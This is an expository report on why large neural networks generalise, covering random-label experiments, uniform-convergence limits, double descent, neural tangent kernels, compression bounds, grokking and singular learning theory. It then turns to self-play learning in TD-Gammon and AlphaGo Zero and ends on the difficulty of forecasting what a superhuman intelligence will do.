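The finite-set formula gives absurd results for networks of this size. A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of bits, often 32, so the set of possible networks is finite. A network with 100 million parameters takes 3.2 billion bits, which allows 2 to the power of 3.2 billion possible networks. The natural logarithm of that number is about 2.2 billion, and dividing by 0.005 gives a requirement of about 440 billion examples. ImageNet had 1,281,167 training images. With that many, the formula guarantees only that training error and true error differ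 by no more than about 2,900 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because two error rates can never differ by more than 100 points.

A network can still do well when its bound is vacuous, but the bound then gives no reason to expect it. The formula counts every possible setting of the parameters, while gradient descent may reach only a small, well-behaved subset, especially with regularisation. Peter Bartlett had proved in 1998 that for one older type of network a bound could depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. So in 2016 it was reasonable to hope that someone would find the right, smaller set to count.

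### Networks that memorised random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in a standard collection of photographs with one chosen at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained standard networks on the collection, with the same settings as for the true labels. Because the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, the networks could learn nothing from them that would help with new pictures.

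Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks ranged from simple ones with one hidden layer to small versions of two successful image classifiers, Inception and AlexNet. All the results below come from networks trained without regularisation.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
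|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels, though Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or at least slow down a great deal. The networks also memorised the labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. When only some labels were random, the networks memorised those and still learned from the rest, but test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

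A large Inception network trained on more than a million ImageNet images, with labels assigned at random from 1,000 categories, reached 95.20% training accuracy. Its accuracy on test images was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

Regularisation did not explain the difference between learning and memorising. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as cropped ones. With weight decay and dropout both on, the ImageNet network still memorised 91.18% of the random labels. With true labels and all three methods off, it got 59.80% of the test images right, against 77.84% with all three on. Eighteen points is a large loss in practice, but 59.80% is almost 600 times better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the one exception was the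 small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels with weight decay on. But turning weight decay off lowered its test accuracy on true labels by less than two points, so weight decay can't have been the main reason it generalised.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few parameters. A network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labels whatever for n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 2,352 numbers, this comes to 102,352 weights, far fewer than any of the networks in the table had. The construction lines the examples up by measuring each of them along one direction, chosen so that no two get the same value. The network has one hidden unit per example, which outputs zero for everything earlier in the line. The first unit's output weight makes the first example come out right. The second unit's weight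 then corrects the second example without disturbing the first, and so on to the end. (Gradient descent need not find this solution, but the experiments showed that it finds others that memorise just as well.)

### What the experiment ruled out

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* that no property of the network or the training method can explain why the network generalised in one run but not the other, since both runs used the same network and method.

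The small Inception network's training and test accuracy differed by about 14 percentage points with true labels and by about 90 with random labels. A guarantee that depends only on the set of possible networks and the number of examples has to cover both cases, so it must allow a difference of about 90 points. This makes it useless for the network trained on true labels.

The VC dimension fails by this argument, and so does a more refined measure, Rademacher complexity, which is the average success of a set of models at fitting random labels. Zhang and colleagues had in effect measured this and found it close to its maximum. Uniform stability fails for a similar reason. It is the most that a learner's results can change when someone swaps a single training example, whatever the examples are, so it is the same whether the labels are true or random.

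The theorems of Vapnik and Chervonenkis remained true, because they gave no guarantee for sets of models this rich. The guarantee from a fresh test set also still held. A few thousand test images were enough to show that the memorising networks did no better than guessing on new images. But theorists lost an explanation of why a network trained on one set of photographs should work on another, and a way to predict whether it would before testing it.

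The experiment did not rule out explanations based on the data or on the particular solution that gradient descent finds. Zhang and colleagues examined one such explanation. When many linear models fit the data exactly, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest overall weights, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. But small weights were a poor guide to performance. On a collection of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised this measure from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), after several more years of work by many groups, still found no satisfactory explanation.

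### A limit on uniform guarantees

Many theorists responded to the random-label result by counting only the networks that training had reached on the given data, rather than all possible networks. For example, they might count only networks whose weights had stayed close to their starting values. Memorising random labels might move the weights further than learning true ones, in which case the bound could differ between the two cases.

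Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how such bounds behave as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to a little over a third of its former value, but several leading bounds rose almost fivefold because the weights moved further when there were more examples to fit. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch, but a bound that rises with more data while the test error falls doesn't fully explain why the network works.

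They then asked whether a better choice of set could help, and constructed cases where no choice does. In the simplest, each input has a few informative coordinates and a very large number of noisy ones, and a linear classifier takes one gradient step for each training example. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. For a new input from the positive class, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score. The noise stored in the weights is unrelated to this input's noise, so it contributes almost nothing, and the classifier is right. For a training example from the same class, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, and changing nothing else, turns the 32 into −32 and makes the score about −28, so the classifier gets all the altered examples wrong.

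This altered data set is just as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform guarantee must hold for all the classifiers that training might produce, on nearly all the samples that might occur. It may ignore a small share δ of the samples, but it has to ignore the same ones for every classifier. So it has to cover some classifier together with its own altered sample, where the true error is close to zero and the error on the sample is 100%. The tightest possible uniform guarantee therefore still allows the two errors to differ by nearly 100 percentage points, even if the set contains only classifiers that generalise very well.

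Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.1. Its error on new points fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all the moved points wrong. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training examples. New cases almost never fall into these irregularities, but a uniform guarantee has to allow for them.

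Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge limits to their result. It does not cover networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It applies to bounds on how far the true error can be above or below the training error, while users mostly worry about the true error being higher. However, nearly all existing methods give such two-sided bounds, and Nagarajan and Kolter found no easy way to make them one-sided. Their two examples prove that uniform guarantees can fail for networks that generalise, but because both are artificial, they do not show how often this happens with photographs or text.

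Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that such guarantees can still do part of the work. They accepted that no useful uniform guarantee covers the trained model in examples like these, and proved the same for a form of linear regression. But one can compare the trained model h with a simpler stand-in Q that behaves similarly. The difference between true error and training error then splits, on average, into three parts:

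true(h) − train(h) = [true(h) − true(Q)] + [true(Q) − train(Q)] + [train(Q) − train(h)]

A uniform guarantee can bound the middle part because the stand-ins form a simpler set. The other two parts measure how much the trained model differs from its stand-in, and they need a separate argument. For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues chose a stand-in that the same method would have learned from data without random errors in the answers. For an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they made the stand-in by discarding a few bits of information about the training data. In both cases they derived bounds for the original model.

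Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated part of this. Deleting the noisy weights from their linear classifier leaves a model that ordinary theory covers, but they objected that this does not fully explain why the original generalises. Negrea and colleagues agree, and their formula shows what remains to be explained, which is why training produces a model that performs so much like a simpler one. The answer must come from the data and from gradient descent, because it does not follow from the size of the set of models.

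## 2017–2026: explanations of why large networks generalise

A network with enough parameters to memorise its training labels can fit the data perfectly with many different parameter settings, some of which do no better than guessing on new cases. An explanation of generalisation has to show why training arrives at a setting that does well on new cases. Theorists have mostly developed their ideas on linear models, which they can solve exactly, and then asked how much carries over to networks.

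### Double descent and benign overfitting

Classical statistics suggests that adding parameters to a model will first lower its test error, then raise it as the model begins to fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that in 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues enlarged neural networks, decision trees and ensembles of models past the point where each could just fit all its training data. The test error peaked near that point and then fell a second time. Belkin and colleagues called this double descent, though others had seen similar curves decades earlier.

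Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n = 100 examples, each with p independent features of variance 1 (drawn from a normal distribution), and each label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ². If p is below n, one set of weights fits best. If p is above n, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and we take the least-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. On average, the noise in the training labels adds this much to the squared error on new cases:

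σ² × p/(n − p − 1) for p below n − 1

σ² × n/(p − n − 1) for p above n + 1

| Features (p) | Error from label noise, in units of σ² | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

With about 100 features, there is hardly any choice of solution, and the weights must be very large to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 features, many solutions reproduce it, and the least-norm solution spreads the corrections across so many weights that they harm predictions about as little as in a model with only 10 features.

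The last column shows the bias, which is a separate kind of error. One hundred examples cover only a tenth of the directions in a space of 1,000, and the least-norm solution misses any part of the signal that lies in the other directions. The second descent is therefore of little benefit in this example, because the model with 1,000 features avoids error from the noise by missing most of the signal as well.

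Benign overfitting, in which a model memorises noise and still predicts well, needs features of unequal strength. Suppose one feature of variance 1 carries the whole signal, and 10,000 others, each of variance 0.0005, are unrelated to the answer. The least-norm solution for 100 examples reproduces every noisy label. It gives the strong feature about 95% of its correct weight and fits the rest of each label with the weak features. To fit the rest of one label, it adds weights in proportion to that example's weak features. This adjustment acts on that example with a strength of about 5 (10,000 × 0.0005), but on any other case with a strength of only about 0.05, because products of unrelated features mostly cancel. The squared error on new cases therefore rises by only about 2% of the label noise's variance. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stored its training noise in much the same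 way.

Noise in the labels also limits what the classical approach can show. If 10% of labels are unpredictable, a classifier that fits its training set perfectly has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that no bound on the difference can then fall below ten percentage points, however much data there is.

Most proofs of benign overfitting concern linear models or closely related ones. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for several older methods, the second descent in the double descent curve disappears if one counts the effective number of parameters instead of the actual number, but they did not address neural networks.

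### The bias of gradient descent

The calculation above assumed the least-norm solution. Zhang and colleagues noted that gradient descent finds this solution by itself in linear models if the weights start at zero. A single example with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answer 5 shows why. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, such as (5, 0), (3, 1) or (1, 2). The gradient is always a multiple of the inputs, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0) they can only end at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. From (4, 0) they would end at (4.2, 0.4). Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure and nobody designed it.

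Adding layers changes the bias, as Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed about ten years ago with deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. Suppose the data contain two independent patterns, whose ideal weights are 3 and 1. A one-layer model learns both at the same relative speed. In a two-layer model, each weight is a product ab. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so a product near zero grows slowly and then accelerates, and this happens sooner for the larger pattern. If both products start at 0.001, and time is measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, then at time 2 the two-layer model has learned 98% of the larger pattern and 5% of the smaller one. A one-layer model starting from zero would have learned 86% of each.

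Learning the larger pattern first helps generalisation if that pattern is real and the smaller one is an accident of the sample. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier updates all strengthen the effect, and that nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions first. But researchers have described this bias exactly only in special cases. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep networks in general minimise any precise measure of complexity. The sum of squared weights can't be the whole answer, since Zhang and colleagues found it a poor guide to test error even in linear models.

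### Infinitely wide networks

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues described a limit in which a nonlinear network trains like a linear model. Suppose that N units feed the output and that the formula multiplies each unit's contribution by 1/√N. If every unit changes by about 1/√N in a useful direction, the output changes by N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. In a very wide network, then, each unit hardly has to change at all, and the output stays close to a linear function of the changes in the parameters:

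f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training such a network is linear regression with one feature for each parameter. Its behaviour depends on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how much a training step on the case x′ changes the output for the case x. If K is large for two photographs, whatever the network learns about one also affects its answer for the other. The kernel follows from the network's design, so theorists can calculate the inductive bias of a design. For these linearised networks they can also predict the average test error accurately, given enough information about the data.

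However, the 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* points out that a fixed kernel can't capture feature learning, in which a network reorganises its internal representations during training. If the kernel of a network for photographs were fixed, its detectors for edges and shapes would have to be present by chance before training. Linearised models also often need many more examples than real networks do.

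Multiplying each contribution by 1/N instead avoids this. Every unit then has to change by an amount of order 1 to have the same effect, since N × 1/N × 1 = 1, so the internal features change too. Simon and colleagues call the earlier kind of training lazy and this kind rich, and illustrate them with a 200-unit network trained to reproduce the output of a three-unit network. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the smaller network's three directions. With a factor of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Practical networks mostly need feature learning, but there is some evidence that language models are close to the lazy case during fine-tuning.

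### Simplicity and compression

Another approach repairs the classical guarantee by treating models unequally. The formula for a finite set of models splits the permitted probability of failure, δ, evenly among them, but nothing requires equal shares. Before seeing the data, one can fix a code that describes every possible model as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A model with a description of K bits then gets the share δ × 2^(−K), and all the shares together come to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every model at once:

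true error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If each parameter takes 32 bits, the bound gives the 2012 ImageNet winner a margin of about 2,300 percentage points, which is useless. Compressing the network to 400,000 bits without changing its answers would reduce the margin to 33 points. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed this far. With 1,000 possible categories for each image, almost any random list of labels takes about 12.8 million bits to record, which gives a margin of 186 points. The bound can therefore distinguish a network that learned from one that memorised, which no measure of the whole set of networks could do.

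PAC-Bayes bounds are a more flexible version. They replace the single model with a probability distribution over models, and the bound gets looser the further this distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. If small changes to the weights don't hurt performance, the weights don't need a precise description, and the bound is tighter. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this in 2017 to get a non-vacuous bound for a small network trained on handwritten digits. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to get non-vacuous bounds for networks at ImageNet scale.

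In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models by restricting training to a form that compresses extremely well. In a second paper they counted individual tokens instead of whole documents as data points, which gave non-vacuous bounds for a model with 70 billion parameters. These later bounds are narrower, because they cover new draws of the next token after passages from the training text and don't directly cover new documents.

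In 2025, Andrew Gordon Wilson argued from results like these that deep learning is "not so mysterious or different". He wrote that reproducing benign overfitting requires only a flexible set of models, a loss that penalises a poor fit, and a preference for simpler models among those that fit. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had already reproduced the random-label experiment with Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method. This is good evidence that memorising noise and generalising well are not unique to neural networks, but it does not explain how training a network produces the preference for simpler models. Wilson also accepted that networks are unusual in other ways, such as their ability to learn features.

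### Grokking and singular learning theory

Even if training favours simple solutions, it can take a long time to reach them. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported an extreme case in 2022. They trained a small network on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this delayed generalisation grokking.

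In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a similar network for modular addition had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them with trigonometric identities. This mechanism formed gradually, well before the test score jumped, and weight decay later removed the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the training and test scores at step 10,000 would have concluded that such a network was merely memorising. Grokking in this form comes from small, artificial tasks, but it shows that a network can be developing something useful internally while its test score stays flat.

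Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains a preference for simple solutions by the volume of parameter space they occupy. If the loss near its minimum is w², the values of w with a loss below 0.0001 span a length of 0.02. If it is w⁴, they span 0.2. The theory assigns each kind of solution a learning coefficient λ, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, and a lower value means more room. In Bayesian learning, where every parameter setting gets a probability according to how well it fits, the probability of a region falls as the following quantity rises:

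n × (loss per example) + λ ln n

A simple solution might have λ = 10, and a complex one λ = 30 but a loss lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution's advantage from better fit is 100 and its penalty for extra complexity is 184, so the simple solution is favoured. With 50,000 examples, the advantage is 500 and the penalty 216, so the complex one is favoured. A learner of this kind can therefore switch abruptly from one type of solution to another as data accumulate.

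*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that classical learning theory made the wrong assumptions and took the wrong limits, and that a useful replacement will probably build on Watanabe's theory. Two gaps remain. First, Watanabe's results describe Bayesian learning, and researchers have not yet shown how closely gradient descent follows it. Second, a preference for solutions that occupy a large volume of parameter space helps only if those solutions are right about new cases.

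### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that partial results like these are developing into a theory, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified cases exactly, such as deep linear networks. They can analyse large networks by taking limits such as infinite width. Simple laws describe some overall measurements of training. Theorists are learning to separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from everything else. Finally, very different systems often behave alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

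One of the laws concerns the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes. If the curvature is h and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the steps diverge when h is greater than 2/η. In the one-parameter example near the start of this report, h was 8, so the limit for η was 0.25 and the steps diverged at a learning rate of 0.3.

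The loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its largest curvature is called the sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using all the data at every step and found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η, the stability limit for a learning rate of η, and then stayed there. The loss kept falling, though unevenly, so training did not require a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness well below the limit. They called this regime the edge of stability.

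A two-parameter toy loss, L = ½vw², shows what can hold the sharpness at this value. The curvature in w is v. If v exceeds 2/η, w oscillates more and more widely. But the slope of L with respect to v is ½w², so wide oscillations push v down, and they die out once v is below 2/η. In a real network, something else keeps pushing the sharpness up, and the two effects balance. Later work by Cohen and colleagues describes the whole path of training as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, and its predictions match experiments closely. No one has yet explained quantitatively what drives the sharpness up in realistic networks.

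It is also unclear how much this law has to do with generalisation. According to LMU Munich's *Paper Deep Dive* (2026), Maria Matveev and colleagues found that the pulls toward low sharpness and small weights conflict at the edge of stability. Neither alone explained which networks did well on new data, and the best results came from a balance between them.

The clearest practical result of this research is a scaling, derived from the feature-learning limit, that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as a network gets wider. With the usual scaling, the best rate falls, so engineers can't simply tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one, as they can with the new scaling. The test loss of large models also follows simple formulas in size, data and computation, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory can reliably derive the exponents in those formulas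 for realistic settings.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, found these applications weak given the paper's confident title. According to the review, most of the research explains facts that experiments had already established, and even the learning-rate scaling can be derived from toy models. The review's more basic objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned, and so can't be used to audit that network.

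A few days later, after reading more of the work on infinitely wide networks, its author admitted to having been somewhat too harsh. The learning-rate result rested on several years of cumulative work by different groups, and experiments had confirmed predictions from that work. The author still thought that a theory of why large networks generalise, or of which features they learn, was far from established. Simon and colleagues would partly agree, since they expect learning mechanics to describe overall quantities and leave the mechanisms inside particular networks to other research.

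### Two theories from 2026

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) extend the tangent kernel to networks that learn features. They let the kernel change and add up its effect over all of training. This divides the possible errors on the training set into two groups. Training reduces the errors in the "signal channel" and leaves those in the "reservoir" unchanged. Their first result is that whatever remains in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction, because the training and test outputs change only through the same parameters.

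The reservoir can't account for noise that a network has fully memorised, because training has removed the corresponding error. Litman and Guo explain this case through the random batches used in gradient descent. A real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. The random differences between batches push in varying directions and partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of that time. In this account, grokking occurs when the changing kernel moves a real pattern from the reservoir into the signal channel.

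With squared error and very small steps, the changes in the training outputs determine the changes in the test outputs exactly. Litman and Guo tested this on a network whose kernel at one point differed from its initial value by 4.8 times that value's size, far outside the lazy case. The predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones. The calculation needs the kernel at every moment of a finished run, so it can only explain a result after training, not forecast it. They also derived a practical rule that made grokking five times faster. It updates a parameter only if the square of its average slope over a batch of b examples exceeds the variance of the slopes divided by b − 1. With 101 examples and a variance of 1, the average slope has to be above 0.1 or below −0.1.

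Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, return to bounds, but give each trained network its own. For a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most about

√( (1/n) × Σ (d_in + d_out) × d_eff )

The sum runs over the layers. Here d_in and d_out are the numbers of units on either side of a layer, and d_eff is the effective dimension of the features entering it, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. For one layer with 1,000 units on each side and 50,000 training examples, the expression comes to 6.3 if the features use all 1,000 directions and 0.63 if they use only ten.

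In Li and Xu's experiments, training reduced the effective dimension, and larger networks often ended up with a smaller one. This would help to explain why adding parameters can improve generalisation. The main obstacle is that the proven bound depends partly on the unknown source of the data. Calculating the bound from the training set alone requires a further condition on the features, and Li and Xu call verifying that condition an open problem.

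### Whether gradient descent is needed

Most of the explanations so far give gradient descent an important role. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) replace it with a learner that picks a network uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. Nobody could run such a learner in practice, but any preference it has for simple solutions comes from the network's design.

The argument compares correct parameter settings with inaccurate ones that also fit the training data. Suppose that a fraction 2^(−1000) of all settings computes the right function. These settings fit any correctly labelled training set. A setting with a true error of 5% or more fits n independent examples with a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ. After about 13,600 examples, the inaccurate settings that still fit are on average a hundred times rarer than the correct ones, so a setting chosen at random from all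 those that fit will almost certainly have a true error below 5%.

The right function can take up this much of the space if a small network can compute it. A large network can compute the same function with a few of its units, as long as the connections from the idle units to the active ones have no effect. The idle units' other weights can take any value. If the small network is 10 units wide and the large one has ten layers of 1,000 units, this constrains roughly 100,000 of the large network's 10 million weights. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024 for weights limited to a finite list of values. Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights, but the small network must also still work when its weights change slightly, because no random draw will hit exact values.

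Experiments give mixed evidence on whether large networks generalise because of gradient descent. In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues generated networks with random weights until some fitted a small set of images, and these generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein used the same method and found that widening networks improved generalisation only under gradient descent, whereas adding layers had a similar effect with both methods. Random sampling is practical only with very few training examples, because a random network almost never fits many.

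The theory's guarantee also weakens when some labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang's bound on the error is roughly the fraction of wrong labels multiplied by the width of the network, so with 1,000 units per layer, one wrong label in a thousand is enough to make the bound useless. It seems likely that network design supplies part of the bias and that gradient descent supplies more, in proportions that probably differ from case to case.

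### The objection to simplicity

Madhow and Wang assume that a small network can explain the data. Compression bounds are small only when a short description fits the data, and benign overfitting needs a signal in the strong features. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to what they see as a common pattern in these explanations, an appeal to the simplicity of a single model. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem connects good generalisation to the simplicity of a set of models, whatever the individual models are like. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an established principle.

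The length of a model's description depends on the language, which complicates explanations based on compression. A code can give any chosen model a short description by giving other models longer ones. The compression bound still holds if someone fixes the code in advance, so there is a theorem of sorts about single models. But it doesn't explain why the networks that fit real photographs should have short descriptions in the codes people happen to use. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss this case and conclude that the bounds depend on an assumption about the learning problem.

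They consider several ways to justify the assumption. Saying that the world is simple is too vague to explain much. People may create some of the simplicity themselves when they collect and organise data. Or the assumption may hold only in particular fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for instance, trace the success of networks on photographs to specific statistical regularities in natural images. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the bias of common networks suits images well but suits some other data, such as tables, poorly. Evidence of this kind seems the most promising, though relying on it means giving up hope of a single explanation for all cases.

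*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a more general answer to the same difficulty. It considers a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range and leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that the rule leaves 0 unchanged too, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits just as well and turns 0 into 9. This rule and the one that leaves every number unchanged each belong to a set of 361 similar rules, so a theory that counts models gives no reason to prefer either set. Past experience can't settle the matter by itself, because using earlier problems to learn which rules to expect is another learning problem, and Wolpert's argument applies to that too.

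Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for predictions that short programs can compute, when those programs may use all the information already available to the learner. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving shorter ones more weight. They prove that another predictor can beat it only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. The proposal largely answers the objection that a program's length depends on an arbitrary choice of language, because the available information takes the place of that choice. The method is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as any predictor the learner could have had access to, so the guarantee is weak if none of those is any good. No computer can carry out the method exactly, and the evidence that today's AI systems approximate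 it is preliminary.

### Averages on familiar data

Most of these theories predict only the average score on cases from the training distribution, and a test set usually gives a better estimate even of that. The bound for the compressed ImageNet network above had a margin of 33 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 points for a fresh test set of 50,000 images. The bounds are valuable mainly as explanations. The laws of learning mechanics can predict some things before training ends, or even before it begins, but only overall quantities such as the sharpness or the best learning rate.

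Some results apply to individual cases. Simon and colleagues cite work that accurately predicts the output of certain image generators from a few assumptions about their biases. Litman and Guo's relation between training and test outputs holds for any input, even one unlike the training data. But using it requires a complete record of the training run, and once training has finished, one could simply run the network on the input. None of the theories provides a general way to tell beforehand which new cases a large network will get wrong.

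The bounds also assume that the training examples are drawn independently from a source that the learner does not affect. A system that produces its own training examples breaks this assumption from the first round.

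## 2016–2026: systems that produce their own training material

Samuel's checkers program was an early system of this kind, since it practised by playing against itself. Such a system doesn't need people to supply examples, and it can go beyond what people already know. But its training data change as it learns, so predicting the result also means predicting the data.

### From backgammon to Go

In 1992 TD-Gammon showed that self-play also works with a neural network. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains how it learned. The network estimated how a backgammon game would end, and the program played the move with the best estimate for the side whose turn it was. It then adjusted the network's weights to bring the estimate for each position closer to the estimate for the next one, much as Samuel's program had done, or to the actual result when the game ended.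 The weights were random at first, and early games often took hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a network with no built-in knowledge of strategy played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. A later version, with hand-designed inputs and a short search, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

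Google's AI laboratory DeepMind took the method much further. Its program AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through self-play, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and the rules of the game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as "its own teacher". The technical account by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, sets out a loop that comes down to five steps:

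1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search tries out 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that have led to good estimates so far, and moves with a high p that it has rarely tried. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches.
3. The more often the search has tried a move, the higher the new probability π it assigns to that move. The program draws its actual move from these probabilities.
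4. When the game ends, the program stores every position with its π and with the winner, z.
5. Gradient descent brings p closer to π and v closer to z, and the updated network plays the next games.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves a, and the last term is weight decay. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%, but the search finds a strong reply to A and ends with 25% for A and 65% for B. Training then shifts the network toward B. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with B and can use its 1,600 continuations to look further ahead.

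The network improves because the search usually picks better moves than the network alone. In a longer run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone reached 3,055. (A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) The rules of Go determine who wins each game, which keeps the network's estimates tied to real results. Self-play also gives the program an equally strong opponent at every level of skill, so it wins half its games. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little from the results.

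After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Search during training is useful but not essential. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program from scratch without it. The program reached about AlphaGo's level in five months on seven graphics chips.

### Predicting the result without the moves

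Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero eventually came to prefer previously unknown corner sequences. It was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn about Go. Even Go experts could not have used human play to forecast what it would do or the order in which it would learn.

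The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had met this problem much earlier, when he tried to write about an intelligence greater than our own. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls an editor replying that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge later wrote in *Technological Singularity* that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future".

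Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky couldn't predict either player's moves, but he could predict that Kasparov would win. A visitor whose friend is driving to the airport can likewise be confident of arriving without knowing any of the turns in advance. The visitor needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

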